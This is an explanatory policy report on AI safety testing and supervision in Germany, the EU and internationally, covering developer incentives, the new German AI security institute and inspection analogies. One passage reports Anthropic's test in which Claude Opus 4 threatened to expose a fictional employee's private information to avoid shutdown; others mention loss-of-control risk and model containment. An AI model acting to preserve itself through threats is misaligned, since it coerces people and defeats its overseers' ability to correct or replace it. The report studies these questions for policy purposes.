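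The most direct evidence on testing time is a Financial Times article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025). It reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Criddle's sources blamed competition, but they were anonymous, and OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That could be true for routine checks, but it is less convincing for dangers that testers discover only after weeks of experimenting.

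Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, the usual summary of a model's properties and tests, until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, as Booth reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google said it was honouring its commitments. The delay doesn't prove that Google tested the model late, but the first users had to trust its testing without a model card to consult.

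Two companies have taken competitors into account in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do so unilaterally, according to Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) in TIME. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This is close to firm A's reasoning when it expects firm B to skip testing, since A would earn 1.5 if it were the only one to test and would still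 suffer from B's carelessness.

There is also evidence against the claim that competition discourages safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct rivals, tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, giving up sales at least for a time. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this was meant to let those organisations repair flaws in their software before others gained similar abilities.

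The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 found that only three of seven developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for capabilities that could help with large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. These three are among the leading companies, where a simple race would also lead us to expect the least testing. Leading companies have more money for testing and more reputation to lose, while a company trying to catch up may find safety work easier to postpone. The example of two equal firms leaves out this difference.

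Schätzl's first two premises are therefore fairly well supported, but in a milder form than the example suggests. Companies still test their models, but competition has weakened the promises that bind them regardless of what their rivals do. These promises would matter most if a dangerous model were also profitable.

### Why developers might want to be regulated

Less than two weeks before the Bundestag debate, Anthropic's chief executive called for better control and slower development of powerful models across the industry, and other AI company heads agreed. The Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked nine researchers for their views. Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, favoured regulation and evaluation, and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

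Lagozinski (2026) reported in the newspaper taz (*Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*) that experts saw no altruism in the companies' request. The Weizenbaum-Institut's interview with the market researcher Sebastian Koth, *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, starts from the apparent contradiction that companies are demanding rules that could restrict them.

The example partly resolves the contradiction. Each firm earns 5 when both skip the test and 8 when both take it, so a purely selfish firm would welcome a law that also bound its rival. It would not want to test first, which is consistent with a call addressed to the whole industry. Selfish motives therefore don't prove that the proposed rule is bad, but they do give the public a reason to examine the details, because a company can also profit from rules that keep competitors out.

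A serious objection to compulsory testing is that it burdens small firms more than large ones. A test costs about the same however many customers a model has. A cost of 2 is a fifth of revenue for a firm that takes in 10, but two thirds for a newcomer that takes in 3. Large firms might support the rule because newcomers could not afford it. This is a particular concern for German politicians who want more European developers, such as Franziska Brantner, since most of those developers would be newcomers.

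The usual reply is to require the expensive tests only for the most powerful models, as the AI Act does. A company that can afford to train such a model can normally afford to test it. This argument will be weaker if training becomes cheap enough for small companies to build models that need expensive tests. The state could then pay for part of the testing, though taxpayers would be covering a developer's business cost.

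TÜV, the German inspection organisations best known for checking cars, demanded independent safety tests for language models such as ChatGPT before they reach the market. TÜV considered it insufficient to involve testers only during development, according to *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). Its proposal would directly address the incentive Schätzl described, because no company could gain time by skipping a test that all of them had to pass. TÜV also has its own interest in the proposal, which would create a large market for organisations like it.

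### How good a test has to be

Even a rule that treats all companies fairly is wasteful if the tests find little. The example assumes that a test removes the whole expected loss, but a real test removes only part of it at best. Without the test, each model causes an expected loss of 5, split equally between the two firms. The test costs 2, so it must remove at least 40 per cent of that loss to be worthwhile for the firms together. If the public also stands to lose 5 from each model, removing 20 per cent of the total loss is enough to justify the test. Greater harm to outsiders therefore strengthens the case for requiring even a mediocre test.

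Nobody can yet calculate what percentage of a real model's risk a test removes because, as Hagendorff and colleagues point out, the risks themselves are hard to measure. A weak test can also do harm if companies and governments treat a pass as proof of safety and relax other precautions.

Developers face this uncertainty too and have more to gain from an optimistic answer, so it doesn't justify leaving testing to them. Given the uncertainty, the law also shouldn't contain a fixed list of tests, which developers would soon learn to pass. In October the Greens called for binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems (Deutscher Bundestag, *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI*, 2026). To keep such requirements useful, someone independent of the developers would have to try the tests on current models and replace any tests that no longer find problems.

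## A state body able to examine the most powerful models

The state could do this work itself. Franziska Brantner suggested something similar in September when she called for a protection plan and a supervisory body, though ПРАЙМ reported no details of either. If a new model turned out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, the plan would at a minimum have to settle who warns the hospitals, who repairs the software, and who may cut off a network. The supervisory body would ideally notice the problem before criminals did, so that the plan could take effect before an attack began, and the plan would oblige someone to act on what the body found.

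Brantner wanted this body to deal with the developers as an equal, which could mean in legal power, technical understanding or both. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a 2026 position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, uses the phrase *auf Augenhöhe* ("as equals") only in the technical sense. It calls for a state institute with the pay and secure equipment to evaluate models at the developers' level, but rejects giving it regulatory powers. Brantner spoke of a supervisory body, so she probably wanted legal powers too. The difference matters because the AI security institute whose opening Germany had announced on 31 August, 25 days before the debate, is tasked with understanding the models and has no power over the companies that make them.

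### Regulators, institutes and security agencies

"Supervision" can loosely cover several kinds of state body that do different work.

| | Regulator | AI security institute | Security agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the company obey the law? | What can the model do, and how well do its safeguards hold? | Who is attacking, and how can the victim stop it? |
| Source of information | Legal demands | Its own tests, usually by agreement with the developer | Incidents, warnings and partner agencies |
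| Power over a model's developer | Can demand changes and impose fines | Usually none | Usually none over the model itself |
| Example | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) |

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can break into the control systems of a power station. An institute with early access could discover this and tell the developer and the government. A regulator would ask whether the developer had looked for the danger and reduced it, and could order the developer to restrict the model. If an attack happened anyway, a security agency would help the power company stop it and warn other companies.

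German authorities do not fit neatly into these columns. The BSI, the national cybersecurity authority, also has enforcement powers. The Federal Network Agency regulates AI systems. Its role could grow, because the states may delegate their own supervision of AI systems to it, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the agency's account of its new tasks. Both authorities now provide the core of the German institute.

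### What it takes to test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Testers need access to it before release, because criminals can use it as soon as it is on sale. Testers also need more than an ordinary customer account, which only gives access to the model with its safeguards in place. If the model refuses to write attack code, a tester with such an account cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or the safeguards are working, so the developer has to provide a version without safeguards. To find out how easily a thief could remove the safeguards, testers need either the model's weights (its parameters) or a way to retrain it.

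Testing also takes a lot of computing power, because a model may fail at a task many times and then succeed. If it succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that completes a certain attack once in 20 attempts on average has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of failing ten times in a row, so a tester who stops after ten attempts will more often than not conclude that the model cannot do it. The tester needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, or 299 if the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. Even at that lower rate, a criminal who makes a thousand attempts would succeed ten times on average.

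Testing a model 299 times on each of 100 tasks takes 29,900 attempts. If each attempt takes two hours, an institute that can run 500 copies of the model at once needs five days. One that can run only 20 needs about four months, and by then the developer may have released the next model. Testers can save time by concentrating on the most dangerous tasks, but only if they know which tasks those are.

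Testing these models takes specialists, because a tester who gives a model poor instructions or the wrong tools will underestimate it. Judging the results also takes expertise. For example, a model's advice on growing a pathogen is too dangerous to test by following it, so someone who knows how pathogens behave has to judge whether it would work. Few people have both this kind of expertise and experience with frontier models, and the developers want to hire them too.

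The premises have to be secure for three reasons. A developer will not lend an unreleased model to an office that might let it leak. For some tests, especially on weapons, testers may need classified information to judge whether a plausible answer is correct. The testers must contain the model, because a state laboratory with weak isolation could cause an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

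Finally, someone has to decide in advance what happens if a model does badly in the examination. The developer might have to fix the model and submit it again, or the government might warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. If this is discussed only after the result, the developer will already have a release date and a strong interest in judging the danger tolerable. An institute without legal powers can advise a delay, but only the developer or a regulator can actually delay the release.

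### The British example

Britain set up its institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It belongs to the science and technology ministry and had more than 250 employees by 2026, according to Bitkom. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives its annual budget as £66 million, or a little over €76 million by Bitkom's conversion. That is roughly €300,000 per employee, which has to cover much more than salaries. The institute also has priority access to government computing power and can pay more than the rest of the civil service.

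The British institute has no regulatory role. Developers voluntarily let it examine unreleased models, and Bitkom says they do so because its research is good and they benefit from it. The British government hired a team of leading researchers and industry experts within the first eleven weeks, and the then prime minister personally helped recruit some of them. The institute has since published an evaluation of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do in cyberattacks. Other British ministries now ask it for advice.

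The arrangement has worked well enough for other countries to copy, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting that even the British institute can have difficulty getting access to models before release. A developer who expects an embarrassing result has less reason to invite testers, so the models that most need outside testing may not get it. The institute can refuse to vouch for a model it has not seen, but it has no power to stop the developer from selling it.

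### The German institute

The National Security Council, a German government committee chaired by the Chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to create the institute, known as DE-AISI. Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes in Seoul just over two years earlier, in May 2024. The council wanted the institute to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models, above all their effect on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also lists examining laws for crises among the tasks. This is the closest the government's plans came to the protection plan Brantner wanted, although examining laws falls well short of deciding who does what in an emergency.

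Public debate probably influenced the timing. Wählisch (2026) recalls in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that Germans had been discussing whether criminals could use Claude Mythos to attack the country's financial system.

| | UK AI Security Institute | German institute (DE-AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | Decision on 8 June 2026, opening announced on 31 August 2026 |
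| Ministry | Science and technology | Digital affairs and interior, jointly |
| Annual budget | £66 million (about €76 million) | Apparently no official figure; proposals of €60 million to €75 million or more |
| Staff | More than 250 | Apparently no official figure |
| Power to forbid or fine | None | None |
| Legal form | Part of a ministry | Undecided |

In its first phase, the German institute is virtual and uses existing capacity at two authorities. The BSI handles cybersecurity, according to Invest in Berlin, a business promotion site that relayed the government's announcement. The Federal Network Agency covers what the government calls safety, as distinct from security. The announcement came at the end of August, but a digital ministry spokesperson had said early that month that this core was already operating. The launch had no photo opportunity or fanfare, according to dpa-AFX's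 *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), whereas in Britain a prime minister had recruited scientists in person.

In a second phase, the government plans to enlarge the institute and have it cover more subjects. The institute would then assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and share security findings with companies and civil society. Its location is undecided again. The Saarland, which wants the institute in Saarbrücken, offered to cover the rent for a time, and Bavaria campaigned for Munich. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because an institute that advises ministries at short notice, sometimes on classified matters, should be near them.

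For Pralle and colleagues, the most important open question is which risks the institute should cover. The June decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while most proposals add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The choice also affects which models the institute examines. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models trained on genomes, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose under the AI Act, so an institute that followed the Act's categories would miss it. But if the institute examined every specialised model, it would soon run out of testers.

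The "first steps" that Marvin Schulz mentioned in September may have included this institute as well as the implementing act. The institute was then less than four weeks old, and it deals with the powerful models that worried the other speakers. The implementing act fits his word "supervision" better, because it creates authorities that can give orders, though only about AI systems.

### Trust or power

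The government deliberately chose an institute without powers. The BSI has said that the institute will not carry out regulation or market surveillance, and the argument is that companies share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector. No law obliges a developer to take the risk of handing over an unreleased model, and it has good reason to refuse if the institute might later become a regulator or pass what it learns to one.

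Pralle and colleagues therefore see a problem with the institute's first home. The Federal Network Agency can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, so a developer could fear that information it volunteered to the institute would end up in such a request. They suggest the institute might share only general findings about frontier AI with the two authorities and keep confidential details about particular developers to itself.

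That might reassure the companies, but it would make a bad test result harder to act on. If the institute finds that a model can disable a common type of industrial controller, the BSI needs to know quickly which controller it is, and the Commission needs to know which model. A general statement that models are getting better at cyberattacks would not help the BSI much. The institute could agree with each developer before testing that its findings stay confidential unless they reveal a severe danger, defined as precisely as possible. Some developers would decline those terms, and a government would then have to decide whether a test was worth having if it could not use the worst results.

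It is also uncertain whether separation from a regulator brings more access. The British institute has no enforcement role, yet it still depends on what companies allow. Developers that sell in the EU must deal with the AI Office anyway, and it can legally demand information from them. The German institute can offer them useful technical feedback before release, but only if its staff are good enough.

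### Bitkom's proposals

Bitkom (2026) welcomed the council's decision on 9 June and focused mainly on staff quality. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, said that the institute would succeed only if it attracted leading international specialists, and that it needed at least as much money as its British counterpart. In its position paper, Bitkom asks for at least €100 million in total for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It would tie the release of the money to success in hiring, so that the institute would not hire people merely because they were available.

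At the British ratio of budget to staff, €75 million would pay for about 250 people. That sum is nearly five times the €15.9 million a year that the federal government expects to spend on enforcing the AI Act. An institute of this size would make Germany much better equipped to study frontier models than to supervise the recruitment and credit software it is responsible for. This could still be sensible if frontier models pose the greater danger.

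The biggest obstacle to hiring is the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a rule that stops bodies funded by the federal government from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom wants a law exempting the institute, and wants the government to set it up as a federally owned limited company (GmbH). Germany has done this before with SPRIND, its agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons. SPRIND may also keep 30 per cent of its yearly federal funding for later years. Under the same rule, the institute could keep €22.5 million of a €75 million budget and spend it on a new line of testing when the models changed, without waiting for the next budget.

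Pralle and colleagues also favour a company but stress that the legal form alone achieves little. SPRIND has its freedoms because parliament wrote them into a law, and the institute would need a similar law. In July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the long-term structure. Until the government decides, the institute has to work with the staff and pay scales of two ordinary authorities.

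Bitkom also asked for a legal basis that would give the institute access to classified material in the medium term. Without that access, staff would have trouble judging how much a model adds to what hostile states or terrorists already know. Bitkom proposed that the digital ministry take the lead, with the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries also involved. The government instead had the digital and interior ministries set up the institute together. This gives the interior ministry, which oversees the BSI, a say, but it risks the slow coordination that Bitkom wanted to avoid.

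Its last main request was that the institute should not duplicate the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. Building the institute's core from those two authorities limits duplication but causes the problem of trust with developers. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes another design, by researchers from several German institutions and Oxford. Kevin Baum, one of them, warned against simply building another centre and proposed an umbrella organisation with links to the authorities, science, industry and the frontier developers. It could draw on specialists employed elsewhere, but would probably be slower when the government needed one clear answer within a day.

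Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies and says these include nearly all the global players. Its members have an interest in a state body that can study AI models but not forbid them. OpenAI has also lobbied for a German institute and offered its experience from abroad, according to its *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register. This support suggests that developers expect to be comfortable with the institute, whereas they might not be with Brantner's supervisory body. That does not make the institute a bad idea, and the pay problem is real regardless of who describes it.

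Bitkom would also keep labour law, consumer and data protection, and AI ethics out of the institute's work because other bodies already deal with them. Die Linke had raised similar subjects in March. An institute with a narrow task can become good at it, but Die Linke would then gain nothing from the institute.

### What the government said it knew

Two sets of written questions from the AfD show the government's position before and after it decided on the institute. The 30 questions of July 2025 (21/823), on autonomous AI systems, took as their main example a test by Anthropic in which the model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The AfD wrote that this had happened in 84 per cent of the scenarios, but the figure refers to repeated runs of one scenario, which Anthropic had constructed to leave the model few other ways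 to avoid replacement. The result shows that the model could make such threats under pressure, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in normal use.

When asked what it knew about the test, the German government replied that it had no further information. It said it generally drew on various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries summarize the research. Anthropic had published its own account of the test, but the government had no means of checking it.

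When asked what it could do, the government mostly referred to the AI Act and the AI Office, which is also meant to watch for unforeseen risks and report to the member states. It planned no national rules for models alongside the AI Act. The AfD had also asked about a moratorium on AI that can modify itself, and the government gave the same answer. Asked about risk analysis by independent ethics commissions before new models are approved, it replied that the Act requires no such approval. The only national measure it suggested was to strengthen the BSI, which it said needed new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems effectively.

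According to the reply, the government spent about €9.4 million on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024. A further €50 million a year went to five university AI centres, which do some research of this kind along with much other work. The government could not yet give a figure for AI safety research in 2025 and 2026 because the budget was unfinished.

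By October 2026 the AfD was asking about a different model, Anthropic's Mythos. The party's questions (21/8325) concerned the model's ability to find weaknesses in existing code quickly, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). This is a more practical worry than a staged blackmail attempt, because defenders can use that ability to repair software and attackers can use it to break in. Which side benefits more depends partly on who gets the model first.

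The Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026) reports a government answer from the following month, which may or may not be the reply to these questions. The government had not been able to prove that anyone directly used generative AI in security incidents at federal bodies, but it assumed that attackers were already using AI to support their work. Both can be true, because investigators see what an intruder did inside a network, and a program written with AI can look much like one written without it. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part. It also means that Germany cannot learn what models can do by waiting for incidents, which is probably the best argument for testing them directly.

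When first questioned in 2025, the government left the assessment of models to the AI Office and published research. By the second set of questions a year later, it had decided that it needed its own experts. Pralle and colleagues point out that until these experts have staff and access, Germany will still depend on what institutes abroad are willing to share.

### The Greens' motion

To prepare their next step, the Greens organised an online discussion, which *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“* (Notz, 2026) announced on 7 October. The announcement criticised the large AI companies' influence on the public debate about safety. It called for political decisions to be based on dangers that scientists can reliably identify, not on sales promises or dramatic risk scenarios alone. Such decisions are hard to make if the companies hold most of the evidence. Rebecca Lenhard, the group's digital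 policy spokeswoman, was to discuss the subject with a Green member of the European Parliament, a professor of international law and a lawyer from a digital rights organisation.

The motion followed at the end of the month. Hausding gives its title, in translation, as "Strengthen AI safety – effectively limit the risks of powerful AI systems" (21/8810). According to the Bundestag's summary, its main demands are that the government strengthen the state's control structures and push forward binding safety requirements.

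"Control structures" could mean, for example, a larger institute, a new authority or more staff for the Federal Network Agency. Any of these would strengthen the state, but only a body with a legal right to examine models would fully meet Brantner's demand. The wording on safety requirements is more cautious, since a government can push forward rules that it cannot make itself. For general-purpose models, this would mean pressing for them in Brussels.

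The first debate was scheduled for 13 November, but committees can take months over a motion, so a vote on the substance was unlikely before 2027. The June committee vote on the Greens' earlier resolution, which only Die Linke supported, gives some idea of the likely result. Governing groups in the Bundestag almost always reject opposition motions, even when they like parts of them, so a defeat would not prove that the coalition opposed stronger controls. The coalition could later adopt one of the ideas under its own name. It can also point to the new institute and say that the state's structures are already getting stronger.

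### What Germany could do alone

Germany could meet a good part of these demands without waiting for the EU, though not the part about power over developers.

| Measure | Germany alone? |
|---|---|
| Protection plan for authorities, hospitals and power grids | Yes |
| Better pay and access to classified material for the institute | Yes, with a federal law |
| Tests of models already on the market | Yes, within the developers' terms of use |
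| Tests of unreleased models | Only if the developer agrees |
| Duty to let a German body test a model before release | Probably needs EU law |
| Binding safety requirements for general-purpose models | Needs EU law |
| Fines under the AI Act for developers of such models | No, the Commission imposes them |

Testing models already on the market is still useful. Some developers publish their models' weights, which a German institute can download to remove the safeguards and examine the model in as much detail as it wants. This would be too late to prevent the release, but the institute could warn German operators about what the model can do. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, an institute with an ordinary account learns less, but it can check whether the safeguards withstand determined misuse.

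It is doubtful whether Germany could require developers to submit models before release. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and Germany could argue that a model able to shut down its power grid is a matter of national security. But a requirement covering every powerful model on the market would closely resemble the product regulation that the AI Act was meant to make uniform, and developers would probably challenge it in court. They could also release their models later in Germany than elsewhere, which would delay access for German customers without protecting German networks, because an attacker can use the model from another country.

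The AI Act offers a more promising route. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and these could presumably come from a national institute. German testers would then examine the model under the Commission's powers, without needing the developer's consent. But each assignment would involve the institute more in enforcement, and developers might become less willing to show it their next model voluntarily.

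## International safety standards and supervision

German testers working for the Commission could use its legal powers, but those powers end at the EU's borders. In a sentence quoted by ПРАЙМ, Franziska Brantner went further and asked for both international safety standards and international supervision. A government can support either without the other. A standard sets what a developer must achieve, and international supervision means that someone outside both the company and its home state checks whether it has done so.

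Suppose governments agree that AI models must not help an untrained person make a nerve agent. To turn that agreement into a standard, they would also need to define what counts as help, how hard testers should try to get round the safeguards, and how many harmful answers are too many, for example by setting a limit of one in 1,000 attempts. If only the developer tests the model against that standard, there is no supervision, even if it publishes the result. An international team that tests the model without an agreed limit and gets three harmful answers can warn of the danger, but cannot say that the developer broke a rule.

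States find standards easier to accept than inspections, because a standard alone doesn't require them to let foreigners into their companies' laboratories. The worldwide standards that Ralph Brinkhaus of the CDU called for in the same month would not have required inspectors. One worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023 and covers how organisations should manage their use of AI. Private auditors can certify that organisations follow it, but it sets no limit on models' capabilities.

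### Existing arrangements

| Arrangement | Members | Binding force | Outside checks | Germany's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that sign | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties | Yes, by the AI Office | EU member |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States and the EU | Binding on those that ratify | Reports to a conference, no inspectors | Through the EU's signature |
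| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members | None | Joint tests, with no right of access | Through the EU |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | Assesses evidence | UN member |
| UN dialogue on AI | All 193 UN states | None | None | UN member |
| US–China incident channel | Two states | Political promise | None | None |

The EU's code comes closest to what Brantner wanted. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They are also expected to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Most large American developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, though xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused altogether. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. For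 an American developer, the Commission is outside both the company and its home country, so Europe already has a form of international supervision, though only for models offered in the EU.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, but a signature without ratification does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty. The convention mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must apply it to their own authorities but have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they may exempt activities that protect national security. A state could therefore comply without testing a frontier model.

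Members of the network of institutes, by contrast, know how to test models but cannot make a developer take part. They have run tests together, partly to find out why the same test gives different results in different laboratories. The EU was a founding member in November 2024, while Germany had no institute of its own until August 2026. The German authorities have contact with the British institute. Two days before the Bundestag debate, the deputy director of the British institute's research unit was on a Berlin panel with officials from the Federal Network Agency and the BSI, according to AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026).

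The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. Its General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel presented its first report in July 2026 without recommending any policies, because its chairs feared that recommendations would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments want assessments that fit political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

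Four days before the Bundestag debate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that a local failure could spread across national borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. This is a good argument for international supervision, but the panel cannot supervise anyone itself. No treaty would have obliged OpenAI to answer the panel's questions if the company had refused.

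The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN had invited all its members, and 2,200 participants came from more than 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about growth and AI adoption. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country with few computers and engineers may reasonably worry more about being left behind than about frontier models built elsewhere.

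UN officials meant the dialogue to complement existing initiatives, not to become a central regulator, and military uses are outside its mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. By then its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, are to seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The chairs of the first meeting noted that views still differed on what form international institutions should take. The New York meeting is therefore unlikely to produce an inspectorate.

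### What Germany wants

Germany belongs to all the broad arrangements, directly or through the EU. In June 2026, Germany also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and raw materials. It is about supply rather than safety, and Tanner and colleagues describe its founding declaration as non-binding.

The federal government's statements stop well short of Brantner's demand. When the AfD asked about a moratorium in 2025, the government pointed to the AI Act. In a speech on the Act published by the Bundesregierung, the digital ministry called for "clever regulation" that makes innovation possible, and said that well-made EU rules could help Germany as a place to do business. The government might support international standards if they extended European rules to competitors. Supporting foreign inspectors would be a considerably bigger step, since they would also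 have the right to examine German developers.

### A foreign model in Germany

The demand matters most for a frontier model developed in the United States or China and offered to customers in Germany. The authorities' options depend on whether the developer keeps the weights on its own computers or lets anyone download them.

| | Germany | EU | International body, if the home state had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
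| Before release | Test with the developer's consent | Require risk assessment if the developer plans to sell in the EU | Test in the developer's laboratory and warn other states |
| Model runs on the developer's computers | Check most German products built on it | Examine it, restrict it or take it off the EU market | Examine it and ask member states to act |
| Anyone can download the weights | Test copies and warn operators | Fine the developer and order it to stop offering the model | Test copies and warn member states |

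The EU has fairly strong leverage over an American developer that runs its model on its own computers. Germany alone would have less, because the developer could more easily give up one country's customers than the whole EU's. A 2025 Bundesrat paper published by Baden-Württemberg argued similarly that, for AI in products, European market surveillance would be much better able than state or national authorities to act against unlawful goods from outside the EU.

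But the Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent, or stop the developer from selling the model to Americans. A European sales ban would leave the same gap as a German one, because attackers could still use the model from abroad.

The US government has more influence over the developer but has chosen to use little of it for testing. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licences. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified. According to Tanner and colleagues, it is unclear whether this access will be used for the tests that an American standards body has separately agreed with five developers. If the German government insisted on testing every American model before release, it would therefore be demanding more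 than the American government does.

The American government can also withhold a model from foreigners. Tanner and colleagues cite a July 2026 article in which Kerry refers to an "embargo" by the Trump administration on Anthropic's latest models. So a home state is willing to interfere with a developer when it sees a national interest, though Germany may not share that interest.

A fine is hard to collect from a Chinese developer with no office or property in the EU, but European authorities can put pressure on the companies that distribute its product. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried this in June 2025, when she reported the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek to Apple and Google as unlawful because it transferred users' data to China. If the two companies had removed the app from their German stores, new users would have had trouble getting it. They could still have downloaded the model's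 weights and run them on a computer in Germany without sending data to China.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in a little over two hours. Every copy works as well as the original, and users can remove the safeguards. The Commission could still fine the developer, and German authorities could check a company that builds a product on the model, but a criminal would ignore these regulators.

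An international body would have to act on such models before their release. It could not ban a model, since only the model's home state can stop its release there, but it could warn Germany that the model was coming. A few weeks' notice would let hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that the model can find.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

People who want international supervision of AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to let the agency's inspectors check their nuclear material. Germany is one of these states, and inspectors from both the IAEA and the EU check the material at its uranium enrichment plant in Gronau, near the Dutch border.

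Nuclear inspections are possible because a bomb needs physical material that is scarce and hard to make. The IAEA plans its checks around the amount that might be enough for a state to make one bomb, about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Plant operators declare how much material came in and went out. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. If the figures don't add up, they ask the operator to account for the missing material.

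The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days therefore needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, the average consumption of more than 100,000 German households. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips. An inspectorate could plausibly count the chips as they leave the factory, visit the data centres that house them, and look for unexplained power use.

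Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the chips are being used for, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. They would need records of the computation and a way to check that the operator had not falsified them, perhaps through security features in the chips or separate monitoring devices. Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust.

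The limits would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 32,000 chips would fall to about 3,600 in two years. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, most of them doing harmless work, or accept that they would miss a growing number of dangerous training runs.

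AI models are also harder to inspect than plutonium without risking theft, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole model. American companies would be reluctant to admit an international team with Chinese members, particularly given the accusations of AI theft between the two countries reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Inspectors could run agreed tests on the developer's own machines and take away only the results, but they would then depend more on the developer to show them the right model.

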